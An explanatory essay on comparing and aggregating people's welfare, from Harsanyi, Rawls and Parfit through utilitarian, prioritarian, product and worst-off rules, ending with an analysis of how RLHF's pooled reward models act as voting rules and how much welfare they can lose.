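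This is a strong reply to critics who cannot say how else they would measure the size of a gain, but a weaker one to someone who thinks pleasures have an intensity that gambles do not reveal. It also concerns only the gaps on one person's scale. Greaves sets aside the question of how to compare Maya's scale with Leo's.

### Where a common unit might come from

Harsanyi's own answer was to imagine changing places. To judge how well off Leo is, Maya should ask how she would feel in the outer district with Leo's tastes, upbringing and temperament rather than her own. Harsanyi represents this with an *extended utility function*, V(position, personal characteristics), which describes how any kind of person would fare in any position. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, V is the same for everyone and its values are comparable.

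Nobody knows what V is. Harsanyi admits that we must rely on our own poor estimates, and that we make more mistakes about people whose culture is far from ours. For example, he may have no way to tell whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art that does not move him enjoy it enormously or are deceiving themselves. He replies to Robbins that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless, and that few important decisions depend on cases as hard as this one. The reply works if there is a fact about V for people to be mistaken about, but Robbins's visitor would propose a V in which caste is one of the personal characteristics.

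We could also look at the comparisons people already make when they give to charity or vote. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, derives the weights from people's concern for one another. The model assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, and it sets the social weight of one person relative to another as the geometric mean of the relative weights that everyone gives them. Suppose Maya counts her own gains eight times as heavily as Leo's, Leo does the reverse, and a neighbour whom the policies do not affect counts them equally. Leo's weight relative to Maya's is then the cube root of (1/8 × 8 × 1), which is 1, so B wins.

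Selfishness attractively cancels out when everyone is equally selfish, but not when some people are more selfish than others. If Maya counts her own gains a hundred times as heavily, Leo's relative weight falls to 0.43 and her favourite policy, A, wins. A city that used this method would have to worry about residents who exaggerate. The method would also reproduce the public's prejudices, since a group that most people care little about would get a low weight.

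Money cannot supply the unit by itself, because choosing the distributional weights that correct for income already requires a comparison between people.

Another proposal is to set everyone's worst option at 0 and best option at 1 before adding up the scores. Economists call this *relative utilitarianism*, and it led to B in the opening example. The method of Zilberstein and colleagues, who scaled each respondent's weights to add up to 1, is similar. Relative utilitarianism gives everyone an equal say in one sense, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. If X and Y are the only options in the example of the five children, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so X wins by four to one and the fifth child dies.

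Peitler and Schlag show how a wider range can correct this. Suppose we also consider imaginary options in which one of the other children dies instead. Each child's scale now runs from death to 1,001 toys, so one extra toy is worth almost nothing on it and Y wins easily. Peitler and Schlag also prove that two ways of slightly relaxing Arrow's framework each lead to a 0–1 rule, if the rule satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, respects unanimity and treats everyone alike. Relaxing independence leads to rescaling over all possible options. Arrow also tacitly assumed that removing an option from the menu never changes how society ranks the rest, and relaxing that assumption leads to rescaling over the menu.

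In both versions, an option that nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the city adds a policy that closes Maya's local ambulance station, which she rates at −1 and Leo rates at 0.5. Maya's range doubles, so after rescaling she rates A, B and C at 1, 0.85 and 0.5. The totals are now 1, 1.45 and 1.5, so C wins. Under Peitler and Schlag's conditions, this can happen only when the new option is worse or better for someone than everything already on the menu, which protects against manipulation by adding middling options. If we rescale over all possible options instead, the result no longer depends on what else is on the menu, but somebody has to decide which catastrophes count as possible.

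Surveys avoid these constructions by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance values one extra point for one person for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices. This treats a rise from 3 to 4 for Leo as equal to a rise from 7 to 8 for Maya. But Leo may mark more harshly than Maya and, as Robbins pointed out, asking people does not settle the matter. Researchers can have everyone rate the same fictional life, then adjust the scores of those who give it low marks. This assumes that people who give different marks only use the scale differently, when they may disagree about how good the life is. Averaging over thousands of people does not help if one culture or age group marks more harshly than another.

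### A transfer that everyone counts alike

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to define a common unit from preferences alone. They begin with a simple case in which everyone's utility equals their money plus some function of everything else. An extra £10 then raises each person's utility by 10, however rich they are and whatever else they have, so money is a common unit.

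Their definition generalises this from money to any systematic change in the situation. Write φ<sub>t</sub>(x) for situation x with *t* units of some transfer added. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same effect as adding 5. The transfer is a shared unit for a set of utilities if, for every person *s*, every situation x and every feasible amount *t*:

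u<sub>s</sub>(φ<sub>t</sub>(x)) = u<sub>s</sub>(x) + *t*

The transfer might be a sum of money, a 1% rise in all consumption, or a shift in the probabilities of a lottery. We can describe it without mentioning anyone's preferences, which makes it an outside standard. It can serve as a unit for someone if she always prefers more of it and if adding the same amount to two situations never changes which she prefers. If a transfer meets both conditions for everyone, each person's utility function is fixed except for its zero point.

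Sometimes no such transfer exists. If A and C were the only ambulance policies, any shift of probability towards A would please Maya and hurt Leo, so no change could count as a gain for both. More generally, Caradonna and Raines prove that, for smooth utilities and under a regularity condition, a shared unit exists exactly when, in every situation, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. Preference data can therefore show that people's utilities cannot share a unit, which is more than Robbins allowed.

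Caradonna and Raines show that when a shared unit exists, the planner's objective is a plain sum of utilities. They assume that the planner compares differences in utility but not levels, and satisfies independence, the Pareto condition and equal treatment. Their proof adapts a 1977 theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who took comparable units as given, whereas Caradonna and Raines supply a reason to call the units comparable. Arrow once said that he had no objection to adding up utilities if there was something to add.

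There may be too many shared units. With policy B available, the city can shift probability to B from both A and C. For each unit of probability taken from A, Maya loses 0.3 and Leo gains 0.6, while for each unit taken from C, Maya gains 0.7 and Leo loses 0.4. Both residents gain from the shift if between 40% and 70% of the probability comes from A. Every mixture in that range is a valid shared unit. To use one, we scale each person's numbers so that the shift counts as a gain of 1 for both.

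| Where the probability comes from | Maya's gain | Leo's gain | Multiply Maya's numbers by | Multiply Leo's numbers by | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% from A, 45% from C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 6.7 | B |
| 50% from A, 50% from C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5 | 10 | C |
| 65% from A, 35% from C | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20 | 4 | A |

Taking more of the probability from A makes the shift less valuable to Maya. Bringing her gain up to 1 then takes a larger multiplier on her numbers, so she counts for more in the sum. All three units satisfy the definition, but each leads to a different policy.

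Caradonna and Raines think this explains why Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, since each choice of which probabilities to shift produces its own set of weights. They also study lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. If the unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, everyone's scale has the same length, and the sum gives the same ranking as 0–1 rescaling. If the unit is a proportional reduction in the chances of everything except the worst prize, or the reverse, the comparable utilities are logarithms. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original utilities, measured from the worst prize, so the result is the product rule that Hall and colleagues recommend when nothing is comparable. For a sufficiently varied population, these units and mixtures of them are the only ones possible. Rules that economists usually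 present as rivals therefore differ only in which probability shift they treat as equal for everyone.

The definition also rules out some popular methods. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households, one of which has twice the income of each of the others and spends 80% of it on one good. The government must choose between a small tax on that good and one on another good that would raise the same revenue. Adding up the income measures favours taxing the other good, because the total loss is 1.31, compared with 1.55 for taxing the first. But this method doesn't meet the definition, because there is no transfer to which all three households' measures assign the same value.

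If the unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the utilities are comparable and the ranking reverses. The loss from taxing the richer household's favourite good is then 0.65, and the loss from taxing the other good is 0.88. A pound in this example counts half as much for a household with twice the income, as it would under the Treasury's distributional weights with an exponent of 1. The example is a good reason to distrust sums of money measures, but it does not establish that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich household as to a poor one. That unit is consistent with people's preferences, but so are others, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among them takes further economic or ethical reasons.

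They also make clear that they are not measuring what anyone feels. If two people have the same preferences, every shared unit gives them the same utility gaps. Robbins's visitor could have the same preferences as a member of the lower caste and still insist that he enjoys everything ten times as much. Their gains would count equally under the definition, but this would not prove him wrong.

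## Choosing a rule for adding up people's welfare

Even if we can compare how well off people are and how much they gain or lose, we still need a rule for combining their welfare. Suppose a council can divide its home-care budget among three clients, Ana, Ben and Cora, in three ways. The numbers measure how well each client would live under each division, and one unit is the same gain for anyone at any level.

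| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cora | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 7.74 | 200 | 2 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 7.35 | 216 | 6 |
| R | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 | 7.83 | 288 | 4 |

The *sum*, or utilitarian rule, picks P. A *prioritarian* rule also adds, but it first applies a concave function to each person's welfare, so a gain counts for less the better off the person already is. With square roots, raising Cora from 2 to 4 adds 0.59 to the total, while raising Ben from 8 to 10 adds 0.33, and this rule picks R. The *worst-off rule*, or maximin, compares options only by their lowest welfare level and picks Q. Computer scientists often call this rule "egalitarian", as in *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026), although it does not value equality for its own sake.

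The *product rule* multiplies everyone's welfare and picks R. It is also called the Nash rule, after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it for bargaining. Under this rule, doubling Cora's welfare exactly makes up for halving Ana's. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, as *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) points out, so the product rule is mathematically a prioritarian rule too. Network engineers call a version of it *proportional fairness* and use it to share capacity on the internet.

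All four rules belong to one family, in which a small gain for someone whose welfare is *w* counts in proportion to *w*^(−γ), and γ sets how much priority the worse off get. The sum has γ = 0, square roots have γ = 0.5 and the product has γ = 1. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the worst-off rule. Plan R wins whenever γ is between about 0.36 and 2.4, so the council does not need an exact figure. The British Treasury's exponent of 1.3 adjusts for the fact that extra money adds less to the welfare of people who already have more. Here the numbers already measure welfare, so choosing γ is a further moral judgement.

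### What each rule assumes

We can test what a rule assumes by changing the scales and seeing whether the winner changes.

| Rule | Original numbers | Cora's numbers × 5 | 10 added to Cora's numbers | 10 added to everyone's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | P | Q | P | P |
| Sum of square roots | R | Q | P | P |
| Product | R | R | P | P |
| Worst-off | Q | P | P | Q |

As with Maya and Leo, adding up welfare requires only a common unit, and the worst-off rule requires only that welfare levels be comparable between people. Multiplying welfare requires neither, but each person's zero point cannot be set arbitrarily, which is why Hall and colleagues measured gains from a fixed benchmark.

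The square-root rule needs the most information. Adding 10 to everyone's numbers leaves every comparison between people unchanged but changes the winner from R to P. A prioritarian who uses square roots therefore has to say what kind of life counts as zero, as well as how to compare people.

If one person's welfare is 0, the product and the lowest score are both 0, however well everyone else does. This is a problem for allocation methods that protect personal data, because they have to limit how much any one person's record can change the result. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives this as a reason to begin with the sum when designing such methods. However, the sum treats a population with half its members at 1 and half at 0 as no worse than one with everybody at 0.5.

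### The separateness of persons

Moving from R to P gives Ana 1 and Ben 2, and takes 2 from Cora. If the three columns were decades in one person's life, plan P might be sensible, because whoever lived through the bad decade would also enjoy the good ones. But Cora gets nothing from Ana's and Ben's gains.

The American philosopher John Rawls made this objection famous in *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He argued that utilitarians take a principle that is rational for one person, accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, and apply it to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own, which merges many people into one.

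Robert Nozick started from the same thought. He wrote that there is no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good, and that there are "only individual people" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022). But he and Rawls drew different conclusions. Rawls proposed arranging social and economic inequalities to benefit the worst off. Nozick would have objected to all four rules. He defended rights that nobody may violate to increase a total, and he rejected the search for the best distribution because most goods already belong to someone.

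Rawls connected his view with Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, called this a forced reading of Kant. He argued that using someone as a means is using her body, her abilities or perhaps her property, and that refusing her a resource she had no prior claim to is none of these. He added that the argument also applies to Rawls's own rule. Choosing Q instead of R takes 3 from Ana and 2 from Ben to give Cora 2. If the council uses Cora when it chooses R, it seems to use Ana and Ben when it chooses Q.

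Cora may have the stronger complaint because she would be the worst off. That is a good reason to favour her, but it depends on how badly off she is, not on her being a separate person from Ana and Ben. The separateness of persons explains why the council owes Cora a justification, but it does not determine how much of Ana's welfare the council should give up for Cora's.

### Large gains that the worst-off rule ignores

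Rawls supported the worst-off rule with a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own talents or social position. He thought they would guard against ending up at the bottom. Harsanyi had earlier used the same device to defend the sum, arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, identified two reasons for Rawls's different answer: a whole life is at stake, which justifies great caution, and people behind the veil have no well-defined probabilities.

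Harsanyi replied that nobody lives by such a rule. Under it, someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job, because the plane might crash.

Harsanyi also described a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thought the worst-off rule would give the drug to the patient with cancer, but this is less clear than he supposed. If we measure welfare by remaining years of life, whoever goes without the drug has no years left, so the two options tie. Rawls's tie-breaking rule then compares the next-worst-off person under each option, which favours treating the otherwise healthy patient.

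His other example avoids this problem. A society can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give a person with a severe intellectual disability some training that might teach him to tie his shoelaces. The second person is worse off either way, so the rule requires the training, however small its benefit. Arrow gave a similar case, in which medical procedures keep some people barely alive at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty.

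Rawls answered that such conflicts would not arise in practice, because in a just society the prospects of the worst off rise with those of the better off. Arrow found this clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. And if everyone's prospects did rise together, the worst-off rule and the sum would lead to the same policies.

A better defence is that Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and markets, and warned that they might not suit other cases. This answers many of the counterexamples, but it also means that an engineer who applies the worst-off rule to a power grid, or to training a language model, cannot simply rely on Rawls's argument.

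Concave rules give priority to the worst off without this difficulty. If a new plan gave Ana and Ben 100 each and Cora 5.9, the worst-off rule would still rank it below Q, where everyone has 6. The square-root and product rules would both score the new plan much higher than Q.

### Equality and priority

People who prefer Q to P often say that they care about equality. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguished two views they might mean. One is that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. The other, which he called the *Priority View*, is that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are.

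The first view faces the *levelling-down objection*. Suppose a disaster under plan P reduces Ana and Ben from 10 to 2 and leaves Cora at 2. Inequality disappears, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the disaster made things better in one way. In Parfit's more extreme example, sighted people lose their eyes and blind people gain nothing.

Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can say that the disaster made things worse overall. Parfit (2012) thought this reply was not enough, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts can make an outcome better. Whether he was right depends on whether the disaster was good in any respect, and some egalitarians think it was.

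The Priority View avoids the objection because it concerns people's absolute levels of welfare. Parfit compared it with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, Cora's gains matter more because her life is going badly, regardless of how Ana's is going.

Engineers can level down by accident. Hall and colleagues compare an option that places burdens of 1 and 2 on two people with another that places a burden of 3 on each. The second option scores better on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, and on several other indices that engineers use to measure fairness, although it is worse for both people. None of the four rules would lead to this mistake.

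Prioritarians still have to say how much priority the worse off should get. Parfit imagined a world in which half the people are at 100 and half at 200, with neither half aware of the other. Many would prefer everyone to be at 140, but the unequal world is better under the product rule, because 100 × 200 is 20,000 and 140 × 140 is 19,600. Someone who prefers 140 for all has to give the worse off more priority than the product rule does.

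Risk poses a more serious problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora can each have a welfare of 5.9 for certain, or share a gamble in which a coin toss gives all three 10 or all three 2. If we judge a gamble by each person's expected welfare, this one is better for all three, since it gives each an average of 6. But it scores lower under a rule that adds the square roots of their welfare after the toss, with an expected 2.29 per person against 2.43 for the certain option. Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a rule other than a weighted sum will face conflicts like this. A prioritarian can avoid them by applying the square root to expected welfare instead, but then has to give up one of those conditions.

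### Many small benefits against one large harm

Giving priority to the worse off also does little to answer a different objection to adding. In 1998, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described an accident in a television transmitter room. Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* gives a version in which a worker has fallen onto electric cables and is in agony. Turning off the power would make billions of people miss the climax of the World Cup final. Most people think we should turn it off, however many are watching.

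Suppose the worker's welfare will fall from 10 to 1 if we wait, and each viewer's will fall from 10 to 9.999 if they miss the climax. Maximizing the sum means leaving the worker there once there are more than 9,000 viewers. Using square roots raises the threshold to about 13,700, and using the product raises it to about 23,000. Of the four rules, only the worst-off rule requires rescuing the worker whatever the size of the audience.

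Scanlon compared people's complaints one at a time. No single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the worker's, and the viewers cannot combine theirs. But if we never combine complaints, it is hard to explain why we should save a thousand people instead of one from the same injury. Scanlon later said that the part of his book on this problem seemed to him the "least satisfactory" (Zhang, 2024, *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*).

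Many philosophers accept *limited aggregation*, which adds up harms only when they are close enough in size to the competing harm. Kowalczyk's *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* describes the judgements behind this view. People would save one person's life rather than prevent any number of others from losing a finger, but they would let one person die to save enough people from losing an arm.

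The view that one death is worse than any number of lost fingers runs into difficulty because enough lost fingers can outweigh a lost arm. Suppose 100 lost arms are worse than one death, and 100 lost fingers are worse than one lost arm. Then 10,000 lost fingers are worse than 100 lost arms, and so worse than one death. No objective function can represent all these judgments, because it would have to score 10,000 lost fingers as both worse and better than one death.

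Utilitarians use the same structure to argue against any limit, and the best-known source of the argument is Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997). The argument starts with a list of harms from death down to a mild headache, each only slightly less bad than the one before. It seems plausible that enough cases of any harm on the list would be worse than one case of the harm above it. If "worse than" is transitive, it follows that enough headaches are worse than a death.

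Someone who rejects the conclusion has to give up transitivity or say where the chain breaks, and any particular break looks arbitrary. But the conclusion may matter less than it seems. If each of 20 steps takes 100 times as many people, it takes 10^40 headaches to outweigh one death, far more than humanity will ever have. The argument shows only that some number is large enough, and that number may be far larger than a World Cup audience.

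Norcross offered another argument in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since we should expect five of them to die. Yet most of us think it reasonable to run such a risk to avoid a day-long headache, for instance by driving to a pharmacy. Together, these judgements imply that one death is better than five million headaches. A follower of Scanlon can reply that each driver can expect to gain from the trip when she sets out, while the worker on the cables gains nothing from the football. This is a good reply where the people who run a risk also benefit from it.

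Repeated decisions create a further problem. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) summarises Parfit's argument about a rule that gives one person an extra year of life instead of giving any number of others an extra minute each. Suppose a million people face this choice a million times, with a different person receiving the year each time. Each person gains one year but forgoes 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, so everyone is worse off than if they had taken the minutes. The argument matters for software, which may make the same decision millions of times. Adding up each person's gains and losses across all the decisions before comparing complaints can answer the argument, but it requires judging the policy as a whole instead of each decision separately.

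### Applying a rule over time

The worst-off rule needs the same care, because its result can depend on whether it is applied to each occasion or to the total. Hall and colleagues describe a controller that assigns a task to two people on two occasions. It can give one person the whole task, which is a burden of 10, or split it, which is a burden of 8 for each. If the controller minimises the larger burden on each occasion, it splits the task both times and each person bears 16 in total. If it minimises the larger total over both occasions, it gives each person the whole task once and each bears 10.

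They also simulated a controller that manages when households draw electricity and charge their batteries. The controller forecasts each household's costs and the discomfort of using power at inconvenient times. It then plans several hours ahead to optimise the sum or product across households, or the position of the worst-off household. It carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again. In one test, they reduced the capacity of a power line for six hours, which mainly affected one household with a large demand.

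As expected, the plans made under the sum left nearly all the burden on the households behind the restricted line, while those made under the other two rules spread it across everyone. In the results, however, the worst-off rule burdened the hardest-hit household even more than the sum did. Total costs were also 4% higher under the product rule than under the sum, and 13% higher under the worst-off rule. A plan can leave a household short now and schedule compensation for later, but the controller may replace the plan before then. This was a simulation on a simplified grid, so the percentages may not carry over to a real one, but the results are still a good reason to audit what happens to people as well as the formula.

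### Whose welfare counts

Every rule for adding up welfare requires a decision about whose welfare to count. Rawls developed his theory for a single society, imagined as isolated from all others. Parfit thought that the Priority View naturally covers everyone, because how badly off someone is does not depend on where she lives. An automated system usually covers whoever appears in its data, which often means its users. X's feed formula, for example, scores a post by predicting the actions of the user viewing it, so the score does not change if a false post causes someone who has never opened the app to lose a job.

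The result also depends on whether the rule counts households or people. If a controller counts each household once, a person who lives alone has as much weight as a family of five. Hall and colleagues note that designers can correct this by weighting each household according to how many people live in it.

A council can count everyone's welfare without counting their preferences about other people's lives. If Ben is glad when Cora is better cared for, and the council includes his gladness in his welfare, her care enters the total twice. If it also counts his disapproval of how she spends her evenings, it might restrict her for his sake. Mori proposes that society should defer to each person about choices that affect only her. He proves that a society that does so must maximise a weighted sum of what people want for themselves, and that their concern for others can influence only the weights.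 The proof assumes expected-utility preferences and some separation between what people want for themselves and what they want for others.

That would exclude a neighbour's views on Cora's care but not the noise he hears at home. Suppose Dan receives no care and lives next to the depot where the carers park. His welfare is 3 under plan P, 9 under Q and 4 under R. If the council includes his welfare, all four rules choose Q.

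## How AI training combines people's preferences

The people who rate a chatbot's answers may disagree as sharply as the council's three clients, but the standard training method treats their ratings as if they all came from one person. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the three steps of this method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A company first trains a language model on examples of good answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, raters choose the answer they prefer in each pair, and the company uses their choices to train a *reward model*, which can score any answer. Finally, the company trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from how it behaved after the first step.

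The second step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry formula*, a two-option version of the formula that researchers use to infer preferences from clicks:

chance that a rater prefers X to Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of X − score of Y)))

If answers X and Y have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If X scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores five points higher, its chance is 99%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so if X and Y are the only answers and raters prefer X 73% of the time, X ends up one point ahead.

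### Pooling as a voting rule

Suppose 60% of raters prefer X by 2 units and 40% prefer Y by 10, and each rater chooses according to the formula. The first group picks X 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so X wins about 53% of all comparisons. The pooled reward model scores X 0.11 higher than Y, and the chatbot learns to give X. Yet Y's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8.

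The strength of the second group's preference has little effect on the data because a person can choose Y at most 100% of the time. Someone who prefers Y by 5 units already picks it in 99% of comparisons, so doubling the preference hardly changes how often they pick it.

Collecting more verdicts would not help, because a different population could produce the same anonymous data. If every rater mildly preferred X, by 0.11 units, X would also win 53% of the time, but X would then be the better answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) prove more general versions of this result.

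Even the figure of 2.8 depends on a comparison between people. It relies on consistent choices being evidence of strong preferences, but a rater who always picks Y may only be careful. Most of the theory assumes that utility and consistency are linked in the same way for everyone. This is a convenient way to compare satisfactions, but Robbins, who asked how they could be compared, would not have accepted it.

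Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the pooled scores rank answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the data. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from well-off families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority save a little time, but a poorer student may miss out on the money for college.

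With three or more answers, the winner can depend on which answers the company happens to compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's utility | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B's utility | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the data and the others are equally common, pooling favours answer 2, which also has the highest average. If answer 3 makes up 4%, pooling favours answer 1, because answer 1 beats answer 3 more often than answer 2 does. The result changes even though no rater has changed her mind, which breaks Arrow's condition that irrelevant alternatives should not matter. Whoever assembles the comparisons therefore influences the result, perhaps without knowing it.

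Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen using 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the possible replies as the options. In 306 questions, changing how often each reply appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could change the winner. Near-copies of an answer can also distort a ranking. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), earlier work found that reweighting the Bradley–Terry fit in a certain way protects against this distortion.

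Pooling can also favour answers that nobody likes much. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count even though they have the lowest average utility.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, so if every rater prefers X to Y, X gets the higher score. But the result assumes the reward model can score each answer separately. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others.

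*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. It proves that Bradley–Terry fitting can then rank answer Y above answer X even though every rater prefers X. The fitting can also fail to produce the ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even though some set of weights would produce it. The proof covers nearly all convex loss functions, so switching to another standard one does not help.

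*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the idea of the proof. If two answers have almost identical features but everyone ranks them the same way, putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. Fitting the model therefore sets the weights to suit other, more contested pairs, and those weights can reverse the unanimous ranking. The reversal may do little harm because the two answers are so similar, but it is still awkward for a method meant to learn what people prefer.

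Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect unanimous preferences, and it chooses the one that puts the answers winning the most majority contests as near the top as possible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry fitting on both synthetic and real data, but it is still an open question how to run it efficiently with many answers.

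### How much welfare pooling can lose

These failures could be rare or do little harm. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss by *distortion*. This is the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β converts them into Bradley–Terry points. If β is 5, someone with the strongest possible preference picks the better answer 99% of the time.

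Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, and 9.2% of raters value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 90.8% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. The few who love A choose it almost every time, the many who slightly dislike it choose it 45% of the time, and the two effects cancel. Every pair of answers then splits the raters 50–50, so the data contain no hint that A is special. But A's average utility is 0.092 and every other answer's is 0.036. With many answers to choose from, a method that sees one comparison from each rater will almost certainly miss A and lose a factor of 2.5. In general, no such method can guarantee a distortion below

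(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

RLHF can do worse. If the chatbot can move as far as it likes from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the bound above, which makes the maximum 6.4 when β is 5. If that movement is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model almost never gives. The fit gets C's score right but makes the scores of the other two answers, A and B, less accurate, and may rank them in the wrong order. The limit then keeps the chatbot away from C, so it has to choose between A and B using those inaccurate scores.

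*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the limit. It looks for a model whose answers win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other permitted model, so it doesn't need a score for each answer. Those other models include the one with the highest average utility, so the chosen model's average utility can't be too far below the highest.

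All these figures are for the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much ordinary chatbots lose. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how badly RLHF can do under a limit on drifting when the starting model generates the compared answers, a condition that would rule out their example with C.

### Measuring what a model does to each person

Distortion is a single figure for a whole population. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out what a trained model does to each person. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and they summarise a model by its *impact vector*, which has one number for each feature:

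impact = average over choices of (features of the first option − features of the second) × (chance of choosing the first − ½)

A person's welfare is then

welfare = sum over features of (value the person puts on the feature × impact on that feature)

Zero is what the person would get if the model tossed a coin between the two options.

Suppose a chatbot faces two kinds of choice equally often. In one, the first answer has one more unit of detail than the second, and in the other it has one more unit of caution. Always picking the more detailed answer has an impact on detail of ½ × ½ = 0.25, and always picking the more cautious answer has the same impact on caution. Priya values a unit of detail at 4 and a unit of caution at 1. Tom, who dislikes detail, values it at −3 and caution at 1.

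| Model | Picks more detail | Picks more caution | Priya's welfare | Tom's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| Highest average with nobody below 0 | 67% | 100% | 0.58 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Pooled RLHF | 51% | 73% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Each person's welfare is linear in the impact vector, because it is calculated by multiplying each impact by a fixed value and adding the results. If one model's impact vector is halfway between those of two others, each person's welfare under that model is also halfway between their welfare under the other two. Welfare is not linear in the model's internal weights, since doubling them does not double its chance of picking an answer. The possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, because each chance can be anything from 0 to 1. Finding the highest average welfare is therefore a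 linear programming problem, which computers solve easily, and it remains one if we require a minimum welfare for each person.

In the second row, the minimum protects Tom by making the chatbot give the detailed answer two-thirds of the time instead of always. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a minimum like this works by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here Tom's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while Priya's stays at 1/2. Setting everyone's minimum as high as possible gives the worst-off rule. A designer can also let people lose something if the public gains enough, or set a minimum for a group based on its members' average preference. With a group minimum, some members can fall well below it even when the group meets it.

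Unlike averaging, setting a minimum score of zero for each person does not require comparing Tom's units with Priya's, because changing Tom's unit cannot change whether he is better off than with a coin toss.

The third row follows from another of their theorems. If the chatbot faces the same mix of choices as the raters did, pooled RLHF gives everyone the same welfare as picking a random rater for each choice and copying that rater's answer. Priya and Tom both want caution but pick the cautious answer only 73% of the time, so the chatbot copies their inconsistency. Training harder to maximise the same scores would push both percentages in the row towards 100, leaving Tom as badly off as in the first row.

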